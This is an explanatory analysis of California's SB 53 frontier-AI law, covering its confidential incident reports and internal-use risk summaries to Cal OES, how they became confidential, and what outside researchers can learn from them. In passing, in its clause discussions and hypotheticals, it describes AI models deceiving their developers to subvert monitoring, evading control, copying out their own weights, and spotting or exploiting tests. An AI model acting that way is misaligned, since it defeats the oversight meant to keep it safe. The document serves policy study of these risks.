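# California's SB 53 incident reports and whether they can reach outside researchers

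## SB 53, the agency that receives its reports, and the researchers who want them

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the safety of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The industry calls these "frontier" models, and they include the ones that run ChatGPT and Claude. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California was the first state to enact a statute specifically on frontier AI, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy.

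SB 53 mainly requires companies that build frontier models to publish some documents about how they handle the gravest risks and to send others to the state in confidence. Most of the confidential documents go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. These documents may describe what went wrong with a model, or what a company thinks could go wrong with models that only its own staff use. Outside researchers have few other ways to learn this.

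### Which companies and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses two thresholds to determine developers' duties. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later training by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

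Few companies cross the computing threshold. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that, by outside analysts' estimates, "only a few" models were above it. They named OpenAI and xAI among the developers and expected other major laboratories to join them soon. They also noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would have fallen below the threshold, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Training methods are also improving, so a dangerous model may one day need less computing than the law assumes. Starting in 2027, the California Department of Technology must therefore advise the Legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

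The duties revolve around one term, catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
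- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without a frontier model, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

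This is a small part of what people usually mean by AI harm. It excludes human criminals who use cloned voices to defraud thousands of victims a little at a time, and chatbots that give bad medical advice to one user after another. The documents California collects can therefore inform only the part of the AI risk debate that concerns rare and very large events.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024 and would have gone much further. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for legislators less than three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, describes the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took about the same amount of computing as SB 53's threshold and cost over $100 million to train. It would have set up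 a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and auditing standards. Developers would have had to build in the means to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offences.

Researchers could have read redacted versions of the records that developers produced under SB 1047, which would have been public. The state's Attorney General would also have received them and could have asked for the full versions.

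Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed its successor, SB 53. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but that any rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

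He then asked a group of academics and policy experts to work out what such rules might look like. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which reported in June 2025. Much of its advice was about how a government could obtain evidence. It recommended a system for reporting harmful events, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, arguing that this combination would add the most evidence. It also drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. The group said AI companies know more than anyone else about their own models, and it wanted that knowledge to be "accessible to policymakers and external experts".

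SB 53 adopted part of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "very light-touch". Developers must explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, but the state sets no standard for doing it well. The law drops the board and the compulsory outside audits, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. It still singles out models by the computing used to train them, which was the feature Newsom had criticised most sharply, and adds a revenue test. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, raised the same objection in 2025. Newsom may have minded the threshold less once crossing it brought a duty to disclose instead of a set of engineering rules, but that is a guess. He presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

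### What the law makes companies write

SB 53 gives rise to five kinds of document from companies and their staff.

| Document | Who writes it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Published on the company's website |
| Transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Published on the company's website |
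| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also file | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Employee report of a serious danger or a breach of the law | Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, in confidence |

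Anyone can read the published documents, except for passages that a company redacts with a stated reason. These documents are better known than the confidential ones, and much of the commentary on SB 53 concerns them. What follows is about the confidential documents, especially the two kinds that go to Cal OES. All the confidential documents are exempt from the Public Records Act, the California law that lets anyone request state records.

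An incident report covers something that has already happened. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An internal-use risk summary, normally produced every three months, condenses a company's own assessments of the catastrophic risk that could arise from the models it uses in-house.

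The second kind of document exists because of a gap in what companies must publish. A company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the California Legislature defines as making the model available to a third party. A company could use a new and stronger model for months to write its software or run its experiments without publishing a report on it. Its published framework must describe in general how it manages internal use, but the particular findings go to Cal OES. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the summaries important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

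### Why an emergency agency

Cal OES is an emergency management agency with no history of regulating technology. It began in 1943 as the State War Council and took on its present role over the following decades. In a disaster it coordinates the state's response, moves aid between regions, and deals with the Federal Emergency Management Agency on California's behalf. Its stated mission is to protect lives and property against "all hazards and threats". Between disasters, its work includes planning, training, grants and services for victims of crime.

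SB 53 does not explain why the Legislature chose Cal OES to receive the reports, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk suggests a reason. Cal OES would have to handle a chemical release, a mass-casualty attack or a billion-dollar cyberattack whether or not an AI model had played a part. In its findings, the Legislature likewise justified incident reporting on the ground that the authorities need prompt word of emerging dangers so that they can respond. Cal OES also already handles material that the public does not see, since state law treats it as a law enforcement organisation that may receive criminal intelligence (Micheli, 2020). And without a Board of Frontier Models, the reports needed an existing office to go to.

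Within Cal OES, the reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the state wrote into law in 2018. Cal OES runs the center with the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* describes it as the central hub of state government's cybersecurity work, meant to share information and make attacks less likely and less severe. The center's SB 53 web page links to a portal where developers and the public can file incident reports, and developers can also file their internal-use risk summaries.

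The choice of Cal OES surprised some readers of the law. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an early lay summary, noted that the bill "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". The choice also matters to researchers, because an emergency agency collects information to act on it and shares it with those who need it to respond. SB 53 gives Cal OES only a small role in building a body of evidence for scientists. Beginning on 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual incident report with anonymized and aggregated information.

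### Who else wants the evidence

Several groups outside the AI companies and California's government try to judge how dangerous frontier AI is. The most prominent joint effort is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The second edition appeared in February 2026.

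The report synthesizes existing research. Its writers don't conduct inspections and have no power to demand documents, so what they can say about a company's models depends largely on what the company or others have made public. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the 2026 edition and may well know things that it could not cite.

The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The International AI Safety Report is meant to complement the work of bodies like this, which also cover broader matters such as human rights, fairness and privacy. Among national institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute studies advanced models and supplies part of the international report's secretariat, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek. METR, a research non-profit and independent evaluator,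 measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete on their own and investigates whether they could escape human control. University researchers work on the same problems, usually with less access.

Some of the researchers who would use evidence on AI incidents also helped shape SB 53 by advising California to gather it. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer were lead writers on the report that Newsom commissioned, and both belong to the writing group of the 2026 international report. Singer also co-wrote the Carnegie explainer on SB 53.

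*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about the risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Part of the problem is that developers have information that everybody else lacks. The report discusses this gap and notes how little outsiders can see of the models that companies use internally. It also treats the value of incident reporting as untested. This caution is fair because nobody has yet shown that a scheme like California's yields data good enough to change an assessment.

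It also finds that models have become better at telling a test from real use and more often exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. This makes records of what models do outside tests more valuable. SB 53's fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, counts only when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A few well-documented cases of this kind would give assessors evidence that laboratory experiments cannot.

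Internal use is even harder to study from outside. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot easily verify a company's account of its own internal use. In 2026, however, METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is better than relying on press releases, but SB 53 does not require any company to let an evaluator in. An evaluator needs the company's agreement to get this access, and so has reason to be careful about what it publishes.

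If a company had found in the spring of 2026 that an unreleased model was deceiving the staff who monitored it, badly enough to meet the law's definition of an incident, it would have had to tell Cal OES. A researcher in London or Montreal would have learned nothing through the official channel at the time, and might at best have recognised the case months later from the anonymized information in the annual report. If the company had only assessed the danger and judged it tolerable, it would also have sent a summary to Cal OES, but the annual report covers only incidents and need not mention that summary.

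One reason the California Legislature gave for passing SB 53 was the need to "provide the government and the public with timely and accurate information". It is fairly clear what the government will receive, but less clear what outside assessors could learn from the confidential reports, by any route, and how soon.

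## January to September 2025: how the reports became confidential

The two kinds of document that companies now send to Cal OES became confidential in separate steps. Lawmakers exempted incident reports from the Public Records Act in July 2025, in amendments meant to strengthen the bill. They took companies' assessments of internal use out of public view in September, when they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. Supporters and opponents both quoted the report that Newsom had commissioned, and each side had some support in it.

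### What the California Report recommended

Newsom's working group published a draft report in March 2025 and, on 17 June, a final version that incorporated public comments (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Yoshua Bengio was one of the experts who reviewed the draft.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any particular bill, but it recommended a system of compulsory and voluntary adverse event reports and argued for it in detail. American agencies already run such systems for aircraft accidents, vehicle defects, vaccine reactions and cyberattacks. The main attraction for AI is that a regulator that collects reports of bad outcomes can learn of risks nobody predicted. Pooled reports can also show that several companies' systems share a weakness. The burden on companies is low because they have to report only when something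 goes wrong.

The group also expected difficulties, including the cost of reading and investigating reports. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's mandatory reporting scheme for cyberattacks is estimated to cost several billion dollars over ten years, though the group thought the benefits were probably far larger. Some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests that compliance can be poor even when reporting is mandatory. If California receives few AI incident reports, researchers will therefore have to ask whether few incidents happened or companies failed to report them.

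The group advised starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because broad criteria had brought other schemes too many uninformative reports. Agencies would then review the reports regularly and might have the power to widen the list. SB 53 adopted the short list but did not give agencies that power. The Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the list of incidents.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted the reports to reach agencies with expertise in the relevant field. They accepted that the government could keep reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information, and suggested that agencies might pass anonymized findings to other developers. They did not mention independent researchers in that discussion. But in their chapter on transparency, they observed that academics, journalists and civil society are often the first to notice harm from a technology,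 and said policy should often favour public disclosure. A company's assessment of its own models seems closer to what that chapter covers than to an accident report.

The same chapter contains a warning about security that industry groups later quoted. The group wrote that companies can publish general details about a model's risks without harm, but that "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" call for care, and that people who can fix a flaw should hear of it before everyone else. It rejected "security through obscurity" as a strategy for AI. It also thought that companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, provided the government kept it secure.

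### July: a public document and a private one

SB 53 began as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, and its official subject line still described it that way in July. By 8 July it also required companies to publish safety documents and report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, summarizes that text and then gives the amendments Wiener had agreed to make.

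Under the 8 July text, developers had 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Attorney General, who was to be the only recipient. A company also had to post on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, on a schedule it set for itself. It could redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it had to describe what it had removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Researchers could have compared how companies judged the dangers of models that no outsider could use, although companies would have chosen what to assess and might have redacted heavily.

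The summary of the 8 July text lists no exemption from the Public Records Act. The exemption first appears in the amendments for the 16 July hearing, where it covers incident reports, reports from employees and summaries of audits. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on public access to official records, so the amendments included the justification that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reason is stronger during an emergency than a year after a company has dealt with the incident, but the exemption has no end date.

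Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the package as a gain in openness. They worried that if only the Attorney General saw the reports, other decision-makers might overlook serious risks. The amendments therefore allowed the Attorney General to share reports with the Governor, the Legislature, state agencies and the federal government, and required an anonymized annual report from 2027. The staff explained both changes but did not comment on the exemption. It was part of the same bargain as the annual report, and was added two months before the better-known cuts of September.

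Two other July amendments would have given outsiders more information. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety protocol. The auditor would have had access to everything the company produced under the law. The Attorney General would have received a summary and used it in the annual report. The staff chose 2030 because few firms were yet able to do such audits.

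The amendments also added a fifth kind of reportable incident, in which a model reached one of its developer's danger thresholds for the first time. Reports of this kind could have provided evidence without anyone being hurt, and probably far more often than the other four kinds. But because companies would have set their own thresholds, the number of reports would have been hard to compare between companies, and a company could have avoided reporting by setting its thresholds high.

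### September: what the amendments changed

The next major version of the bill is dated 5 September. For a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had been narrowed to address opposition concerns. The table shows the changes that affect reporting, with the July amendments in a separate column.

| | Text of 8 July | Amendments for the 16 July hearing | Text of 5 September |
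|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Who must report incidents | Developers above the computing threshold | Those that also have over $100 million in revenue | All developers above the computing threshold |
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Much the same | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
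| Model deceives its developer outside a test | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Assessments of internal use | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Public Records Act exemption | None | Incident reports, employee reports, audit summaries | Incident reports, employee reports, internal-use summaries |
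| Annual anonymized report | None | Attorney General, on incidents, employee reports and audits | Cal OES on incidents; Attorney General on employee reports |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | Not yet set | $10 million | $1 million |

The cuts to the incident list removed events that researchers would want to know about. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run a copy. In July, the bill would have required companies to report any theft of weights. After 5 September, the theft of a frontier model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, would not trigger this part of the law unless somebody died or was injured as a result. Likewise, if a company lost control of a model and it wrecked another firm's computers, this would not count as a loss-of-control incident unless somebody was hurt.

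The September text was broader in one respect, as it again required incident reports from developers with less than $100 million in revenue, whom the July amendments had exempted. It also required companies to state whether an incident involved internal use, which would help anyone trying to separate accidents inside laboratories from harm to customers.

Under the change to internal-use assessments, companies would give the state summaries instead of the assessments themselves, and the public would not see even the redactions and the reasons for them. Committee staff changed their argument to match. In July they had written that publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" understand and prepare for the risks. In their September analysis, they still made the point that grave dangers may arise before a model's release, but no longer mentioned experts or the public in this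 connection.

The Legislature also added a finding that the authorities need prompt notice of emerging dangers. It appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, but not in the July findings. By September, incident reporting was mainly a way to alert officials, and anything the public learned from it would come through the annual report.

The July text also protected contractors and other outsiders who assessed catastrophic risk if they reported a danger to the authorities. The September text protects only certain employees, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had lost their protection. A company may invite such people to examine a model before release or while only its own staff can use it. If they find something alarming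 and the company does not report it, they have less legal protection for going to the state themselves.

### The industry's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, opposed the September text unless lawmakers amended it further. They thanked Wiener for the changes so far but objected to the new summaries. They called a report every three months unnecessary, without explaining in the published part of their letter what interval would be better. The text already let a developer follow another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing.

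Their more serious argument was that criminals and foreign adversaries would try to steal the summaries, since Cal OES would hold several companies' accounts of how their most powerful models might cause a catastrophe. Without "ironclad safeguards", the three groups wrote, the law could make people less safe. The bill did require Cal OES to protect the summaries and limit them to staff with a specific need to know. Whether the agency could do so would depend partly on money. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, cites an official estimate that the agency's new duties might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, plus the cost of setting up the reporting system.

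To support the point, the three groups quoted the California Report's warning about specific vulnerabilities and claimed that it applied to this level of disclosure. But Bommasani and colleagues had been writing about disclosure in general, and had said that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government had good security. The warning supports strict security at Cal OES and keeping technical details of an unrepaired flaw from the public. It does not show that researchers should never see a general account of what companies found, because Bommasani and colleagues had said that companies could publish such an account without undermining security.

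Opponents had argued more directly against publication in July. A coalition led by CalChamber compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting its camera positions and guard routines online. The Chamber of Progress, another technology lobby group, said that even explaining a redaction could reveal business secrets or weaknesses. These objections carry weight against publishing a company's defences in detail, but less against publishing, for example, its estimate of how likely it is that a model could escape its monitoring. The company could already remove anything from such a document that would help an attacker.

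The industry groups objected to the 15-day limit because a company may not know all the facts by then. CalChamber's coalition had raised this in July, and the three groups repeated it in September. They were probably right about that, but an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether internal use was involved. The September text also let a company file an amended report when it learned more. New York's legislature had recently passed a bill that allowed just 72 hours. Researchers still have reason to treat first reports as provisional, and the missing facts would matter a great deal if Cal OES based its annual figures on reports that nobody had updated.

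In July, CalChamber's coalition also objected that developers who release a model for others to modify may never learn what happens to it afterwards, so they cannot report incidents in systems they do not control. This is a sound point about openly released models in particular, and a longer deadline would not solve it. California's reports will probably contain more information about models that companies run on their own servers than about models that anyone can download. Reports from members of the public could fill some of the gap, but Cal OES does not have to review them.

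### The case for the compromise

Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of imposing technical rules, as it thought SB 1047 had wrongly done. It listed the confidential summaries of internal-use risk among the bill's requirements and did not object to them. It also said that it and many of its competitors already did much of what the bill required.

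The letter is good evidence that at least one affected company thought the duties were bearable. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. This argument is strongest for published documents, because customers, competitors and researchers can see when one company's are thin. Only the state can compare confidential summaries, so the pressure on companies would depend on how closely Cal OES read them. Anthropic did not claim that secrecy would improve the reports, though it might, because a company may be franker with an agency than on its own website.

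The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In July, Secure AI Project wrote on behalf of a wider coalition that companies were managing grave risks with no duty to report serious incidents. It also quoted the California Report's case for combining compulsory and voluntary reports. These are strong arguments for a reporting scheme, but the bill the coalition was defending at the time required companies to publish their internal-use assessments and report any theft of model weights.

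The sponsors were still listed as supporters in September, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the week before. The same caution applies to Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, two supporters that study AI safety and would have been likely readers of the assessments that companies no longer had to publish.

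## The law as signed: what developers must report, and when

SB 53 requires a company to report an event only if it meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident, so that definition largely determines what the state, and later the public, can learn from the reports. Newsom signed the narrow definition that lawmakers had settled on in September 2025. It is in section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code, and an event meets it by satisfying any one of four clauses, which cover model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and deception. All four concern frontier models. The California Legislature encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with less powerful general-purpose models.

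### The four clauses

The clause on weights applies when someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out of the company's systems, and the act "results in death or bodily injury", a condition lawmakers added in the September amendments. The clause does not limit who does the copying, so it seems to cover a model that sends its own weights to an outside server as well as a spy or a dishonest employee. It excludes thefts that cause only financial loss, and it does not apply between a theft and the first injury, when a warning would be most useful. It probably also excludes a criminal who uses a stolen password to run the model through the company's ordinary service, because he does not access the weights.

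Loss of control of a frontier model likewise counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though the injury need not be serious. A developer would have to report an incident in which a model escaped its operator's control and drove a warehouse robot into a worker, breaking his finger. This clause would not apply if the model instead erased a hospital chain's billing records, even at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

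The law does not define loss of control, but its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests a model acting against the wishes of the people running it. It is less clear whether the term covers a chatbot that talks a user into hurting himself. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it coached people to kill themselves. A regulator could argue that the developer in such a case has lost control of what its model tells people. The developer could answer that the user was in control throughout and that the model gave bad answers, which is a different problem.

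The clause on catastrophic harm covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It therefore incorporates the full definition of catastrophic risk, including its list of dangerous conduct and its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It is unclear whether the actual harm has to reach that threshold. Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier chatbot's expert advice to make a nerve agent and kills 40 people. Only this clause could apply, because nobody stole any weights, and the chatbot obeyed its user and deceived no one. On a literal reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties, so the developer has nothing to report. On a looser reading, the risk materializes when the attack happens, whatever the final toll. The Legislature instructed that SB 53 be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes",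 which favours the looser reading, but a company's lawyers could reasonably defend the literal one.

A catastrophic risk must also be foreseeable. Bommasani and colleagues had valued incident reports chiefly because they can reveal risks that nobody predicted, and a strict reading of "foreseeable" would exclude those risks. After a disaster, a company would probably struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable, since the law already lists the broad types of danger.

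The deception clause is the only one that requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It does not cover a model that deceives a customer, or one that lies to its developer about having finished a task if the lie does not help it get round the developer's controls. It may not cover a model that openly switches off a monitor.

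The exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception. Researchers may run such tests many times a day, and reporting every case would make the other reports hard to find. The exclusion would not apply if a model fooled its monitors during a test of its programming or hacking skills.

The requirement of materially increased risk is the vaguest part of the definition. The Legislature set no baseline for the increase, so a company could compare the deceptive model with an honest one, or with what it believed about the same model the day before. The company makes this judgment itself, and if it decides that the risk has not increased enough, it files nothing and Cal OES has nothing to check. This is unfortunate for researchers, who have the most to gain from this clause. Deaths and billion-dollar losses attract police and reporters, so a report on them would mainly add details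 about the model's part in events already known to the public, whereas a model's deception of its own developer may leave no sign outside the company.

Some law firm summaries are unreliable on the duty to report deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists only the other three kinds of incident. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) includes deception but leaves out the exclusion for tests and the requirement that the deception show increased risk, which makes the duty sound much broader than it is.

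### A second definition for employees

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice, once in the reporting chapter and once in the whistleblower chapter added to the Labor Code. The whistleblower definition includes theft of model weights that results in death, bodily injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property", but the reporting chapter's clause on weights does not mention property. The whistleblower definition also covers general-purpose models of any size, while the reporting chapter covers only frontier models.

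The difference has a limited effect, because the Labor Code uses the term only to identify which employees are protected, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. To make a protected report, these employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. If thieves sold a model's weights to a rival firm and the developer lost a fortune, an engineer whose job was to prevent this would be a protected employee. But the company would have no duty to tell Cal OES, so its silence would not violate SB 53. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the theft itself created a danger of catastrophe. The Legislature did not explain why the two definitions differ, and the difference may be an oversight.

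Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argued that these thresholds are far too high, and that employees should not have to wait for such dramatic events before they can safely speak up. She pointed out that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, protects whistleblowers without any monetary threshold. Her list of incidents leaves out deception, and she somewhat overstates the difficulty of speaking up safely, since an employee can report a danger before any harm occurs. She is probably right that companies would find plenty to dispute in the definitions in court.

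### What goes into a report

Under the codified section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the reporting mechanism that Cal OES sets up must include four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description of it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

SB 53 does not require developers to report the model's name, the number of people hurt, how the company found out, how long the problem lasted, which safeguards failed or what the company did about it, and a two-sentence description could comply. Cal OES could presumably add questions to its form, since the four required items are a minimum, but the law does not expressly authorize the agency to require answers.

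The company's reasons why an event qualifies as an incident may be the most useful item for outsiders. The company has to explain which clause the event falls under, so Cal OES could count incidents by kind without classifying them itself. Neither this item nor the one on internal use would help anyone understand why an incident happened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

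### Deadlines

| Duty | Who owes it | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| Urgent disclosure | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority |
| Amended report | Nobody; it is optional | No deadline | Cal OES |
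| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES |

The 15 days run from the day a developer discovers an incident. An analysis for the California State Assembly in September 2025 described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. That would be much stricter, because a model might deceive its developer for months before anyone noticed. The Legislature did not explain what counts as discovery. A company's engineers may know all the facts about a model's behaviour weeks before its lawyers conclude that it meets the definition, and the company could argue that the 15 days began only when the lawyers reached that conclusion. In November 2026 a panel of experts recommended cutting the limit to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but the change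 was not yet law.

The 24-hour duty requires the developer to tell an authority suited to the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority may be Cal OES but does not have to be. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this correctly, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the urgent report as going to Cal OES.

The 24-hour reporting duty applies only to critical safety incidents. Except under the deception clause, an event does not qualify until harm has begun. If a company learns that thieves have its model's weights and are about to use them against a water treatment plant, the danger is imminent. But nobody has been injured yet, so there is no critical safety incident and the 24 hours do not start. Any responsible company would call the police anyway, though SB 53 would not require it to.

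It is also unclear whether a company that has told the police within 24 hours must still report to Cal OES within 15 days. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the urgent one, which could mean that the urgent disclosure replaces it. The better reading is that the company must do both, since a quick call to the police serves a different purpose from a written report. If companies took the other view, some of the gravest incidents could be missing from the annual incident report, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The urgent disclosure must also be "as required by law", which a company might read as limiting the duty to cases where another law already requires disclosure.

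A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one but does not have to. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore leave a first report that met this exception uncorrected, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

Some incidents could also go unreported to California. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, even if they do not require reporting to California. This would spare developers duplicate paperwork, but unless the federal agency passed the reports on, Cal OES would have fewer incidents to review and include in its annual report.

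### The internal-use risk summary

Even if no incident occurs, large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from their own use of their frontier models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. SB 53 does not define "reasonable" or require the agency to approve the schedule, so a company could propose to report once a year, or whenever it starts using a new model. Summaries from different companies may therefore cover different periods, which would make them harder to compare.

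SB 53 requires a company to summarize "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which leaves room to do very little. This duty does not itself require the company to carry out an assessment. That requirement comes indirectly from the company's published framework, which it must follow and which must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A vague framework could therefore lead to few assessments and thin summaries. SB 53 also sets no minimum content for a summary, so a company need not name the models, explain its methods or estimate how likely an accident is.

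The meaning of "internal use" is also uncertain. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's development, storage, use and deployment separately, which suggests that training a model or storing its weights is not "use". A company could argue the same about testing. Giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment either, so it requires no transparency report. A model at that stage may be the company's most capable, and it could be left out of both the public documents and the confidential summaries. Careful companies will probably include such models anyway, but the summaries may not cover everything a laboratory runs.

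### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to report an incident, fails to send a compliant summary, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so researchers and victims cannot, and Cal OES cannot impose fines.

Frontier developers with $500 million or less in yearly revenue must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they do not. Davis Wright Tremaine also wrongly tells its clients that the 15-day duty applies only to large developers. For both reasons, any count of incidents is likely to be less complete for smaller developers.

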